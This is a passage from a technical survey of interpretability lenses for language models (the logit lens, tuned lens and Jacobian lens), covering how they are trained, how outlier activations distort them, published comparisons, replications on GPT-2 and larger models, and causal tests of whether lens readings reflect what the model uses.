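The training compares the tuned lens's probabilities with the model's final ones. If $p$ is the final output for a token and $q_\ell$ is the tuned lens's reading at layer $\ell$, the translator minimises the average divergence

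$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\right]$$

over many tokens, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

Belrose and colleagues started every translator at the identity and trained it on about 66 million tokens, in 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate that started at 1.0 and fell linearly, and a cap on the gradient norm. Where possible, they took the text from the validation split of the model's original training data. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

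They also applied a weight decay of $10^{-3}$, which pulls weights towards zero. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the recipe, writes the translator as $h + Wh + b$, with $W$ starting at zero. In this form, the decay pulls the translator towards the ordinary logit lens. Like the ridge penalty on probes, weight decay hardly limits the use of large coordinates, because an entry of only 0.001 in $W$ lets an outlier of 1,000 change another coordinate by 1.

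Training the translator to match the model's output limits what it can learn beyond the model. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 60% and "Munich" 40%, although its hidden state contains a clue that makes "Berlin" certain. A translator trained on the actual next words would learn to use this clue and predict better than the model. A translator trained on the model's output minimizes its loss by reproducing the model's probabilities. If it gave "Berlin" 99%, its loss on this token would be 1.7 bits instead of 0, even though the prediction would be better.

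This restricts only the translator's output, so the translator could reproduce the 60% and 40% from different information than the later layers use. If the model's output varies with position or frequency, the translator can use an outlier dimension as a shortcut, as a probe can.

### Translators fitted by squared error

A translator can also aim at the final hidden state instead of the final probabilities. Din, Karidi and colleagues proposed this in *Jump to Conclusions*, also in 2023. They fitted a matrix by linear regression, so that $A h_\ell$ came as close as possible to the final hidden state $h_L$:

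$$\min_A\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert A h_\ell - h_L\rVert^2\right]$$

This is quick to compute, but it weights errors by the scale of the coordinates rather than by their effect on the output. Suppose $h_L$ has one outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 100 and 4,095 other coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. A translator that perfectly predicts only the outlier dimension explains 71% of the total variance, but its reading would depend on a single coordinate.

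Outliers account for most of the error, but they don't necessarily worsen the fit for other coordinates. With a full matrix and no penalty, linear regression fits each output coordinate separately, so a large error in one has no effect on the weights for another. The same applies to a diagonal matrix, which has only 4,096 parameters. It rescales each coordinate, so it can shrink an outlier but can't move information between coordinates.

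Low-rank translators are more vulnerable. They save parameters by passing the hidden state through a small number of shared directions, say 16. If an outlier dimension is 90% predictable, using a direction for it reduces the squared error by 9,000, while predicting an ordinary coordinate equally well reduces it by 0.9. Fitting the translator therefore assigns directions to outliers first. If the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B's last layer varied independently, they could take up all 16 directions.

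Massive activations cause the most trouble when the target is an intermediate layer, where they still have their full size. In LLaMA2-7B, the square of a single activation of 2,557 is about as large as the combined squared lengths of 17,700 ordinary hidden states. One sink token among 2,048 tokens would therefore account for about 90% of the total squared length. Standardising the target's coordinates would reduce the imbalance, but with the drawbacks described for probes.

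The KL loss avoids much of this because it counts an error only if it changes the probabilities. With RMSNorm, doubling both $A$ and $b$ doesn't change the reading but could greatly increase the squared error. An error in an outlier dimension can still affect the KL loss through the divisor or the unembedding matrix. These conclusions follow from the formulas. Belrose and colleagues called Din and colleagues' method similar to theirs and left a comparison to future work.

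### The results of 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia. It had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case, and its perplexity varied less between models of different sizes. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens, whose bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. In BLOOM 560M, it improved perplexity whether or not the reading included the model's last layer, so it does more than the older remedy of including that layer.

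Translators trained on one model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained one set on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and compared both on Vicuna. On web text, the LLaMA set's divergence from Vicuna's output was higher by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On conversations, the two sets didn't differ significantly. Fine-tuning apparently changed little in the hidden states that the lens depends on.

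A lens with lower perplexity isn't necessarily more useful. In one application, Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. They recorded each answer's probability at every layer and used a standard outlier-detection algorithm to flag unusual patterns. The table shows the AUROC on five of the nine tasks, next to a baseline that uses no lens and only measures how unusual the middle layer's hidden state is.

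| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was far better than the logit lens on some tasks, but the baseline did as well as the tuned lens on those tasks. Belrose and colleagues note that the tuned lens beat the baseline on only one task, ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens was almost as good.

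### What transfer between layers suggests

Belrose and colleagues also applied each Pythia 12B translator to the other layers. If $T_\ell$ is the translator trained for layer $\ell$ and $L_{m}(T_\ell)$ is its average loss on hidden states from layer $m$, the transfer penalty is

$$P(\ell \to m) = L_{m}(T_\ell) - L_\ell(T_\ell)$$

Penalties were low between neighbouring layers. They had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices, so a translator usually transferred better to a layer whose coordinates varied in a similar way. This fits the idea that translators correct for drift. But as layers get further apart, covariance similarity falls and the penalty rises, so the two would probably be somewhat correlated even if covariance didn't affect transfer.

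Moving a translator from a layer with Pythia 12B's two outlier dimensions to an earlier layer without them worsened its predictions more than moving one in the opposite direction.

A translator that uses an outlier as a source of constants would behave this way. Suppose the outlier is 100 at every token and the translator has to add 5 to some other coordinate. It can store the 5 in $b$, or it can multiply the outlier by 0.05. The solution with the smallest squared weights takes 99.99% of the 5 from the outlier, so the translator loses almost all of the constant when the outlier is missing. A translator trained without the outlier has to store the 5 in $b$, so it adds the full constant on every layer. It may let a new outlier through unchanged, but the logit lens does the same.

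In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues describe the same effect for probes, but they don't test whether it explains the asymmetry in transfer.

Depth could also explain the asymmetry, because the layers with outliers come later and contain more information about the next token. Suppose the best possible loss is 6 bits at layer 3 and 5 bits at layer 10, and both translators achieve it on both layers. The penalty is then +1 bit from layer 10 to layer 3 and −1 bit in the other direction. This difference arises because the formula subtracts the translator's loss on its own layer, not because of outliers. Subtracting $L_m(T_m)$, the loss of the translator trained for the target layer, would avoid it.

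If the two dimensions are extreme only at the first token of each chunk, they can't supply a constant at ordinary tokens. Even an extra loss of 50 bits at one token in 2,048 would raise the average loss by only 0.02 bits. Such outliers could still dominate the covariance matrix. If coordinates ordinarily have a standard deviation of 1, a value of 1,000 at one token in 2,048 gives its coordinate a variance of nearly 490.

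So the asymmetry is only weak evidence that the translators depend on outliers. A direct test would set the two dimensions to their average values before applying a translator and check whether the reading gets worse.

### Later tests

The most unfavourable results so far come from models that process images. A vision-language model turns patches of an image into vectors and feeds them to a language model as if they were tokens. Krojer and colleagues compared several ways of describing these visual tokens in words. They showed GPT-5 the image patch and the top five words from each method, and counted a token as interpretable if at least one word fitted. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

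The paper's own method, LatentLens, compares the visual token with a large collection of hidden states from ordinary captions and finds the most similar ones. It doesn't use the unembedding matrix. The table gives the percentage of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers, for each combination of language model and image encoder.

| Models | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
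| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo 7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

In OLMo, the tuned lens helped at early layers, but at layers 24 to 31 it scored 31 to 44 percentage points below the logit lens. This is surprising because late layers need the least translation, and their translators started at the identity and were trained with weight decay, which should have kept them close to the logit lens.

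The evidence suggests that outlier dimensions are not the cause. Krojer and colleagues took the visual token with the largest hidden state in each model and found that its coordinates were roughly normally distributed, so the vector's size did not come from a few extreme values. They examined only one token per model, so other tokens may have had outliers.

The training target may be a better explanation. Krojer and colleagues trained the connection between the image encoder and the language model on captions, and the loss covered only the caption's words, so nothing trained the model to produce meaningful output at the visual tokens. A translator could match this output closely and still show words unrelated to the patch.

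A lens can return a meaningful prediction that doesn't describe the image patch. On an image of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" for one visual token, while the logit lens returned "potato", which would complete the phrase "couch potato". The tuned lens targets the next word even more directly, so its output can be closer to the model's prediction and further from a description of the patch.

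Training may also have failed for lack of data. Krojer and colleagues used about 1.15 million visual tokens, less than a fiftieth of the amount in the original recipe. Measuring the divergence between the tuned lens and the final output on new images would help decide between these explanations. Low divergence at the late layers would mean that the translators had learned to match the final output, as they were trained to do.

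In other work, replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens made little difference. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether measurements on open models also hold for closed ones. They gave five Qwen and Llama models true-or-false questions, measured the logit of "true" minus that of "false" at every layer, and calculated how closely the models agreed. Agreement was low in the first half of the layers and rose in the second half.

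When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the analysis with tuned lenses, the results did not change significantly. They call the check exploratory because it used a single random seed, only a few depths and a different training budget for each model.

Their measure was also unlikely to reveal a difference. They used squared correlations across prompts, which don't change if a lens favours "true" by the same amount every time or shrinks every gap by the same factor. These are two of the main faults a translator corrects, and both would matter if the measure were entropy, perplexity, or the layer at which a given word first becomes the top prediction.

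In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ran a similar check. They looked for attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text, and scored each head by how much its output raised the answer's logit. Most of the high-scoring heads in Gemma 3 27B were in late layers. The unembedding matrix fits late layers best, which could have produced this pattern, so they corrected the scores with a tuned lens and found that the pattern remained. The method decodes the output of single heads, so an outlier already in the residual stream affects its scores less than it affects an ordinary lens reading.

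### The objection that the tuned lens skips ahead

A translator is trained to predict the final output, so its loss can be low even at layers where the model has not yet computed that output. Critics can therefore argue that the tuned lens skips the computation it is supposed to reveal. If the tuned lens outputs "Berlin" at layer 10, the model may have retrieved "Berlin" by then, or the translator may have learned to map the question to the answer itself.

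A linear map is powerful enough for this. Suppose that at layer 10 the hidden state contains only the topic of a question ("capital" or "currency") and the country (Germany or Japan). The translator adds 4 logits to an answer for each part that matches. For "the capital of Germany", this gives:

| Answer | Topic | Country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Tokyo | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| euro | 0 | 4 | 4 |
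| yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among these four answers, "Berlin" gets a probability of 96%. The reading is correct for all four questions, although the model hasn't retrieved any of the answers at this layer.

The objection matters even more for intermediate steps. To name the capital of the country where a river rises, a model might first identify the country. The country's name has a low probability in the final output, so training penalizes the translator for showing it. The lens could show the capital early and never show the country.

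One reply is that a translator has little freedom. It applies the same affine map to every text, starts as the logit lens, and can't reproduce computations that combine features non-additively. For instance, no affine map can raise an answer's logit exactly when one of two features is present but not both. Translators also transfer well to neighbouring layers, which would be surprising if each had learned its own substitute for the layers it skips. However, neighbouring hidden states differ by only one layer's update, so the same substitute might work for both.

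Causal tests best address the concern that the translator relies on incidental correlations that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also tend to have the most influence on the model's output. In the layer they examined most closely, they found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. These results make it unlikely that the translator relies on such correlations.

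The test doesn't fully answer the objection, because the translator in the example would also pass it. Erasing the country from the hidden state would change both the lens's prediction and the model's. This shows that both depend on the country, but not that the model had already retrieved "Berlin". A tuned-lens reading is therefore best understood as a forecast of the final output, based on the information linearly available at that layer.

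Withholding facts from the translator's training data would test the objection more directly. A researcher could remove every text that mentions Germany or Berlin, then ask the model for Germany's capital. If the translator had memorised the link between the two, "Berlin" should now appear only at the layers where the model itself retrieves it. If "Berlin" still appears as early as before, the translator didn't need to learn that link from its training texts.

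## The Jacobian lens

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by a matrix before decoding it, but it computes that matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it on the model's output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including those it never outputs.

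### Averaging the derivative

A very small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the later layers. It alters the final hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over prompts, positions and later positions:

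$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The Jacobian lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens by default. In practice, it differentiates the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary logit lens. The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus the later updates, so its derivative with respect to $h_\ell$ at the same position is the identity plus the derivative of those updates. The logit lens leaves out the derivative of the updates.

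The readme of *jacobian-lens*, the reference code, describes a slightly different calculation, which sums over the later positions $t'$ and then averages over $t$. For sequences of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens, if every position is included), which the final normalisation cancels.

### How it differs from a fitted map

Suppose a coordinate is 1 at the one token in 1,000 that mentions Germany and 0 at all others. The later layers add its value $x$ to the logit of "Germany". They also map the country to its capital by adding $8\max(0,\,x-0.5)$ to the logit of "Berlin", which is 4 when $x = 1$. The table compares the weights that two linear maps would give this coordinate.

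| Map | "Germany" | "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the model's output | 1 | 4 |
| Averaged derivative | 1 | 0.008 |

The regression predicts the output when $x = 1$, so it includes the result of the lookup. The fitted map therefore shows "Berlin" before the model has retrieved it, which is the skipping ahead that critics of the tuned lens describe. The derivative of the lookup is 8 at the 1 in 1,000 tokens that mention Germany and 0 at the rest, so its average is only 0.008. The averaged derivative therefore shows "Germany", which is what the layer contains.

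Averaging the Jacobian also hides anything the model does only in particular contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each cluster.

The Jacobian lens also has no offset, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The effects on outlier dimensions described here are derived from the formula, not measured. Suppose a persistent outlier is 1,000 at every token and a later layer cancels it by adding −1,000. The Jacobian doesn't include the −1,000, so the lens passes the outlier on at full size. If the matrix is otherwise the identity, "sugar" still leads "salt" by 2.7 logits, as it did with the logit lens. The tuned lens could remove the outlier with its offset. The Jacobian lens also leaves out any other constant that the late layers add, including the large last-layer values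 that raise the logits of common words in many models.

### The published comparisons

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the output, such as "Mars" in a question whose answer is "red". A lens recovered the concept at $k$ if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined results for many values of $k$.

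The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

On the two-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, as measured by KL divergence.

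At predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, with a higher divergence than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", since they did not design the lens to anticipate the output. That is fair, but their own score is lenient, because a concept counts as recovered if it ranks high at a single layer, however many unrelated words the lens shows elsewhere.

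In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives noisy and mostly uninterpretable readings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or that they may store such content in a form that an average derivative across so many layers can't decode. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

In the same layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and without its offset its readings were almost the same as the logit lens's. Since the offset is the same for every text, this is new evidence for the view that the translator itself supplies the common words in early readings, at least in this model.

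### Excluding the first positions

Many users leave the first few positions out of the average because of sink tokens. The main concern is the size of a sink token's derivatives, since nearly every later token attends to it and a small change in it can affect them all. The first token of a 128-token sequence can also affect all 128 positions, more than any other token can, but this alone matters little because it accounts for only 1.6% of the 8,256 pairs of a token and a position it can affect.

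Massive activations can enlarge these derivatives further. Suppose a change of 1 in some coordinate of the first token, before the layer that produces the massive activation, changes an outlier dimension by 1,000, while the same change at any of the other 127 tokens has no effect on that dimension. The average derivative is 1,000/128 ≈ 7.8. The lens adds 7.8 to the outlier dimension for every unit of the coordinate at every token, so readings at ordinary tokens contain an outlier that the model never produces there.

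Once the massive activation has formed, the effect should be much weaker. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the activation raised the divisor in the normalisation from 0.3 to 40, so a small change to the sink token's hidden state changes the next block's input about 130 times less. The exclusion should therefore matter most in the earliest layers. It can't correct the reading at the sink token itself, where the matrix still multiplies the massive activation.

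The number of skipped positions varies between users. Gurnee and colleagues tried dropping the first several tokens, as well as positions with unusually long hidden states, and report no meaningful improvement from dropping early tokens in Sonnet 4.5. Neither their paper nor the code's readme gives a number, but the default is probably 16. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) skipped 16 positions with the unmodified fitting code and describes its settings as the original recipe. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, the documentation of a published lens, also lists 16.

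*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* skips only four positions, to match a lens others had published for Qwen3.5-4B. It also excludes the last position, which has no later position to affect and so contributes little more than the identity. These settings can differ between Jacobian lenses, so they are worth checking before comparing two.

### The replications on GPT-2

The least favourable results come from GPT-2. In an online post, a self-described beginner fitted the lens to GPT-2 Small and recorded how highly it ranked the model's own top prediction on 60 new prompts. It ranked that prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 Medium, it did worse than the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers, and the two differed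 by one rank at the remaining layer.

An error in the code is possible but is not the most likely explanation. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the program reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct numerical checks. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but a fit on 150 gave much the same result.

Skipping early positions made a large difference:

| Positions skipped | Median rank in early layers, averaged |
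|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

The improvement is consistent with early tokens distorting the average. But the first token can't be the only cause, because skipping 16 positions excludes it, and skipping 32 instead improved the rank almost fivefold. Other early tokens may have unusual derivatives because they have little context, or the small sample may play a part. Skipping only the first position would show how much of the problem comes from the sink token. Even a rank of 408 is worse than the roughly 250 that a fixed list of tokens ordered by frequency would achieve on Wikipedia text.

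The post also checked whether token frequency affected the results. The offsets of the final LayerNorm add the same fixed term to both lenses' logits, and this term had a correlation of 0.656 with log frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success therefore came from favouring common tokens, though it still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer. A rank of 40,992 is worse than a random order would give, so the Jacobian lens was pushing the model's predictions down the list.

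Another test kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries and set the rest to zero. The Jacobian lens then had the better rank score at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens over the 60 prompts, and its top five contained only generic tokens such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. For a model with 768 coordinates, 1% of the matrix is about 5,900 entries, or nearly eight full rows, so two dimensions with very large derivatives could take up much of what remained. The reading then depended mostly on these dimensions and showed the same common tokens for almost any text, which improves the rank score.

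These results show that the lens can fail badly on small models, but they are weaker evidence about large ones. The post tests two models of at most 355 million parameters, from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Its main score measures next-token prediction, where the Jacobian lens also came last in Anthropic's comparison. The choice of score doesn't fully explain the poor results, though, because the lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions later, which is closer to its purpose.

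In a second online test, also on GPT-2 Medium, which skipped 16 positions, the raw lens again predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. The strongest directions in its matrix amplified hidden states about ten times as much as the residual connection did, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ improved the score at every layer. Part of this gain is expected, because the lens approaches the logit lens as $\lambda$ grows. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian apparently added some useful information. Some of the samples had only 32 examples.

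### Larger open models

Results on larger models are more favourable. In a public review requested by Anthropic, the reviewer reports that his team reproduced several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts and skipping the first four tokens because their hidden states had unusually large norms. He considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses about a model's reasoning than for confirming them, and expects some false positives. He also notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions.

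For the published Qwen3-8B lens, next-token agreement reveals little about whether the lens detects intermediate concepts. An early version fitted on 100 prompts agreed with the model's top prediction for only 1.1% of tokens at layers 18 and 21 of 36. Yet on a single prompt chosen as a sanity check, which asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the readings at layers 18 to 26 included "Italy".

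*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) ran a more systematic test, asking Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. It recorded the first of the model's 34 layers at which each lens ranked the state or country among its top five words at the city's token.

| Questions | Jacobian lens, median layer | Logit lens, median layer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 on US states | 7 | 22 |
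| 30 on other countries | 15 | 24 |

A wrong state, checked as a control for the US questions, never entered the top five of either lens. Layer 7 is a fifth of the way through the model, so the early layers aren't always as unreadable as they were in Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens had a much smaller advantage for the final answers to questions that the model solved step by step. When those answers were readable before the written reasoning began, the Jacobian lens showed them at most two layers earlier.

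The lens also worked much better for names than for ordinary words. At a country's own token, it ranked the country first or second from layer 1 onwards. For words in antonym and translation prompts, it ranked the correct word only about 200th at layer 4 and often showed formatting tokens, such as HTML tags, instead. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a name has similar effects in most contexts and an ambiguous word does not. An outlier dimension could also produce the same few formatting tokens for many words, especially in Gemma 3, which has very large activations, but they did not test this.

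## Testing whether a lens reading reflects what the model uses

A lens can display a word the model doesn't use in its computation, and it can miss information the model depends on. Checking how often the readings match the final output or contain an expected word doesn't reveal either error. In a causal test, the researcher changes the hidden state and compares the effect on the lens reading with the effect on the model's output.

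### Causal basis extraction

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues introduced a test of this sort called causal basis extraction. They look for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the tuned lens, then remove the same directions inside the model. If $f$ turns a hidden state into probabilities, the influence of a direction $v$ of length 1 is

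$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right] \qquad\qquad r(h,v) = h + \big((\bar{h}-h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The function $r$ sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to its average over the data set and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

The search first finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To measure each direction's influence on the model, Belrose and colleagues erased that direction at every position of a text, ran the remaining layers, and compared the new output with the original.

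At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that the model also uses a token's hidden state to predict later tokens, which the lens does not capture.

Differences in variance could explain much of this correlation. Erasing a direction changes the hidden state more if the component along it varies more, which raises the direction's influence on both the lens and the model. For small changes, each influence is roughly the direction's variance times a sensitivity, which differs between lens and model. Suppose variances and sensitivities are log-normal, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 10 for variances and 2 for sensitivities. The rank correlation would then be about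 0.91 even if the lens's sensitivities were unrelated to the model's. Dividing each influence by the direction's variance would correct for the differences in variance.

A few outlier dimensions alone could not produce the correlation, because the method can extract as many directions as the hidden state has coordinates, and a rank correlation counts each direction equally.

### Stimulus-response alignment

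Influence measures only how much an output changes. Removing a direction could make the lens favour "dog" and the model favour "cat", and the direction would have a large influence on both. Belrose and colleagues therefore also compared the lens's change, which they call the stimulus, with the model's change, which they call the response.

Let $s_j$ be the change in the log probability of token $j$ in the lens's output and $r_j$ the change in the model's output, each minus its weighted average over all tokens. The weight $w_j$ is the token's probability in the model's original output, so rare tokens count little. The stimulus-response alignment is

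$$\frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j\, r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\, s_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\, r_j^2}}$$

Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 50% and "Munich" and "Hamburg" 25% each, and an intervention changes their log probabilities in the lens by +1, −1 and −1. If the model's log probabilities change by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the alignment is 1, because only the direction of the change matters. If they change by 0, +1 and −1, the alignment is 0, even though the model's output changes considerably.

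Belrose and colleagues tested whether Pythia 160M uses the directions that most influence a lens's prediction. One token at a time, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another, randomly chosen text. They then measured alignment, which is how closely the change in the lens's prediction matched the change in the model's final prediction. Alignment was higher at later layers, and somewhat higher at every layer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

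The method itself produces part of the rise towards later layers, because the lens skips fewer layers there. Each lens also had its own ten directions, so the tuned lens's advantage could come from the directions or from the decoding.

Token frequency could also raise the alignment, though no one has tested this. If the replacement shifts both the lens reading and the model's output towards common words, the stimulus and response will agree even if the lens reading contains nothing specific to the text. One could test this by taking the word-frequency direction that Stolfo and colleagues used for their neurons, removing it from both changes, and measuring the alignment that remains.

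### Zero, the mean or a value from another text

The result of a causal test depends on what replaces the removed component. As with a probe's direction, setting the component to zero can damage the model just by removing a constant that later layers rely on. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues replaced the removed component with its mean in causal basis extraction.

A small overlap with an outlier dimension is enough to cause such damage. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, except for a persistent outlier that averages 2,000 and varies by about 40. A researcher wants to remove a concept direction whose entry for the outlier is only 0.05. The outlier contributes 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 to the component along this direction, so setting the component to zero moves the hidden state by about 100, which is more than the combined length of all the ordinary coordinates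 (64). Setting the component to its mean instead moves the hidden state by about 2.

The mean works less well for a massive activation. The next table shows the typical size of the change in a single coordinate. The persistent outlier averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 20. The massive activation is 1,000 at one token in 100, and at the other tokens the coordinate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

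| Replacement | Persistent outlier | Massive activation, at a sink token | Same coordinate, at an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Mean over all tokens | 20 | 990 | 10 |
| Value from a random token of another text | 28 | Usually about 1,000 | Usually 1.4, but 1,000 in 1% of cases |
| Value from the same position in another text | 28 | Almost none | 1.4 |

Replacing a massive activation at a sink token with the mean over all tokens is nearly as drastic as setting it to zero. LLaMA2-7B kept its performance when Sun, Chen and colleagues set its massive activations to their mean, but they averaged only the massive activations. Causal basis extraction averages over the data set, so ablating a direction that overlaps with a massive activation may remove most of that activation from the first token.

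Replacing coordinates with their values from the same position in another text avoids unnatural values in single coordinates, but the resulting combination may still never occur in normal use.

The choice of replacement value affects results on grammar tasks more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the activations of the 1% of units most relevant to each grammatical phenomenon, once with zeros and once with mean values. The accuracy losses from the two replacements correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where mean activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero.

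The same experiment shows why a random control is necessary. Setting the selected units to the mean lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop had little to do with which units were selected.

### Clamping three massive dimensions

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured how changing a model's largest coordinates affects it. Li fixed the three massive-activation coordinates at zero or at their median, before and after every layer, and compared this with fixing three random coordinates. The table gives the next-token prediction loss and the average share of attention that the start marker received.

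| Model | Loss, intact | Loss, clamped | Attention to start marker, intact | Attention to start marker, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia 410M | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Fixing the random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. Llama's loss of 14.1 is higher than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, assuming the loss uses natural logs, as is usual.

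This damage does not show that the three coordinates contained the next word. In Llama, clamping them eliminated the attention sink, and the freed attention spread over many other tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia the sink survived, so the damage must have had a different cause. Removing a large coordinate also shrinks the divisor in the next normalisation, which enlarges all the other coordinates.

Zeroing random coordinates is too mild a control for this question, because zeroing a coordinate of ordinary size hardly changes the hidden state. Replacing an activation with its median doesn't help much either if the activation is extreme only at the first token, because the median is then the value at an ordinary token. Using values from the same position in another text would be more informative.

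Li notes that the experiment covered only eight sequences and that clamping at every layer is harsher than changing a value once. Still, increases of 4.5 to 10.9 are unlikely to be sampling noise. A lens study that zeroes a direction overlapping with these coordinates could find a large effect on the model even if the lens had decoded nothing the model uses.

### Behaviour that changes without a readable answer

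The opposite error is to conclude that the model has no relevant information because the lens shows none. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the logit lens with function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state.

Nadaf computed the function vector for naming capitals, for instance, by averaging the hidden states at the last token of 15 prompts, each with five worked examples. He then subtracted the average for the same prompts without examples. He tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model.

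Steering counted as successful if the model's accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was in its top ten for more than 10% of examples.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't show the answer | 10 | 1 |

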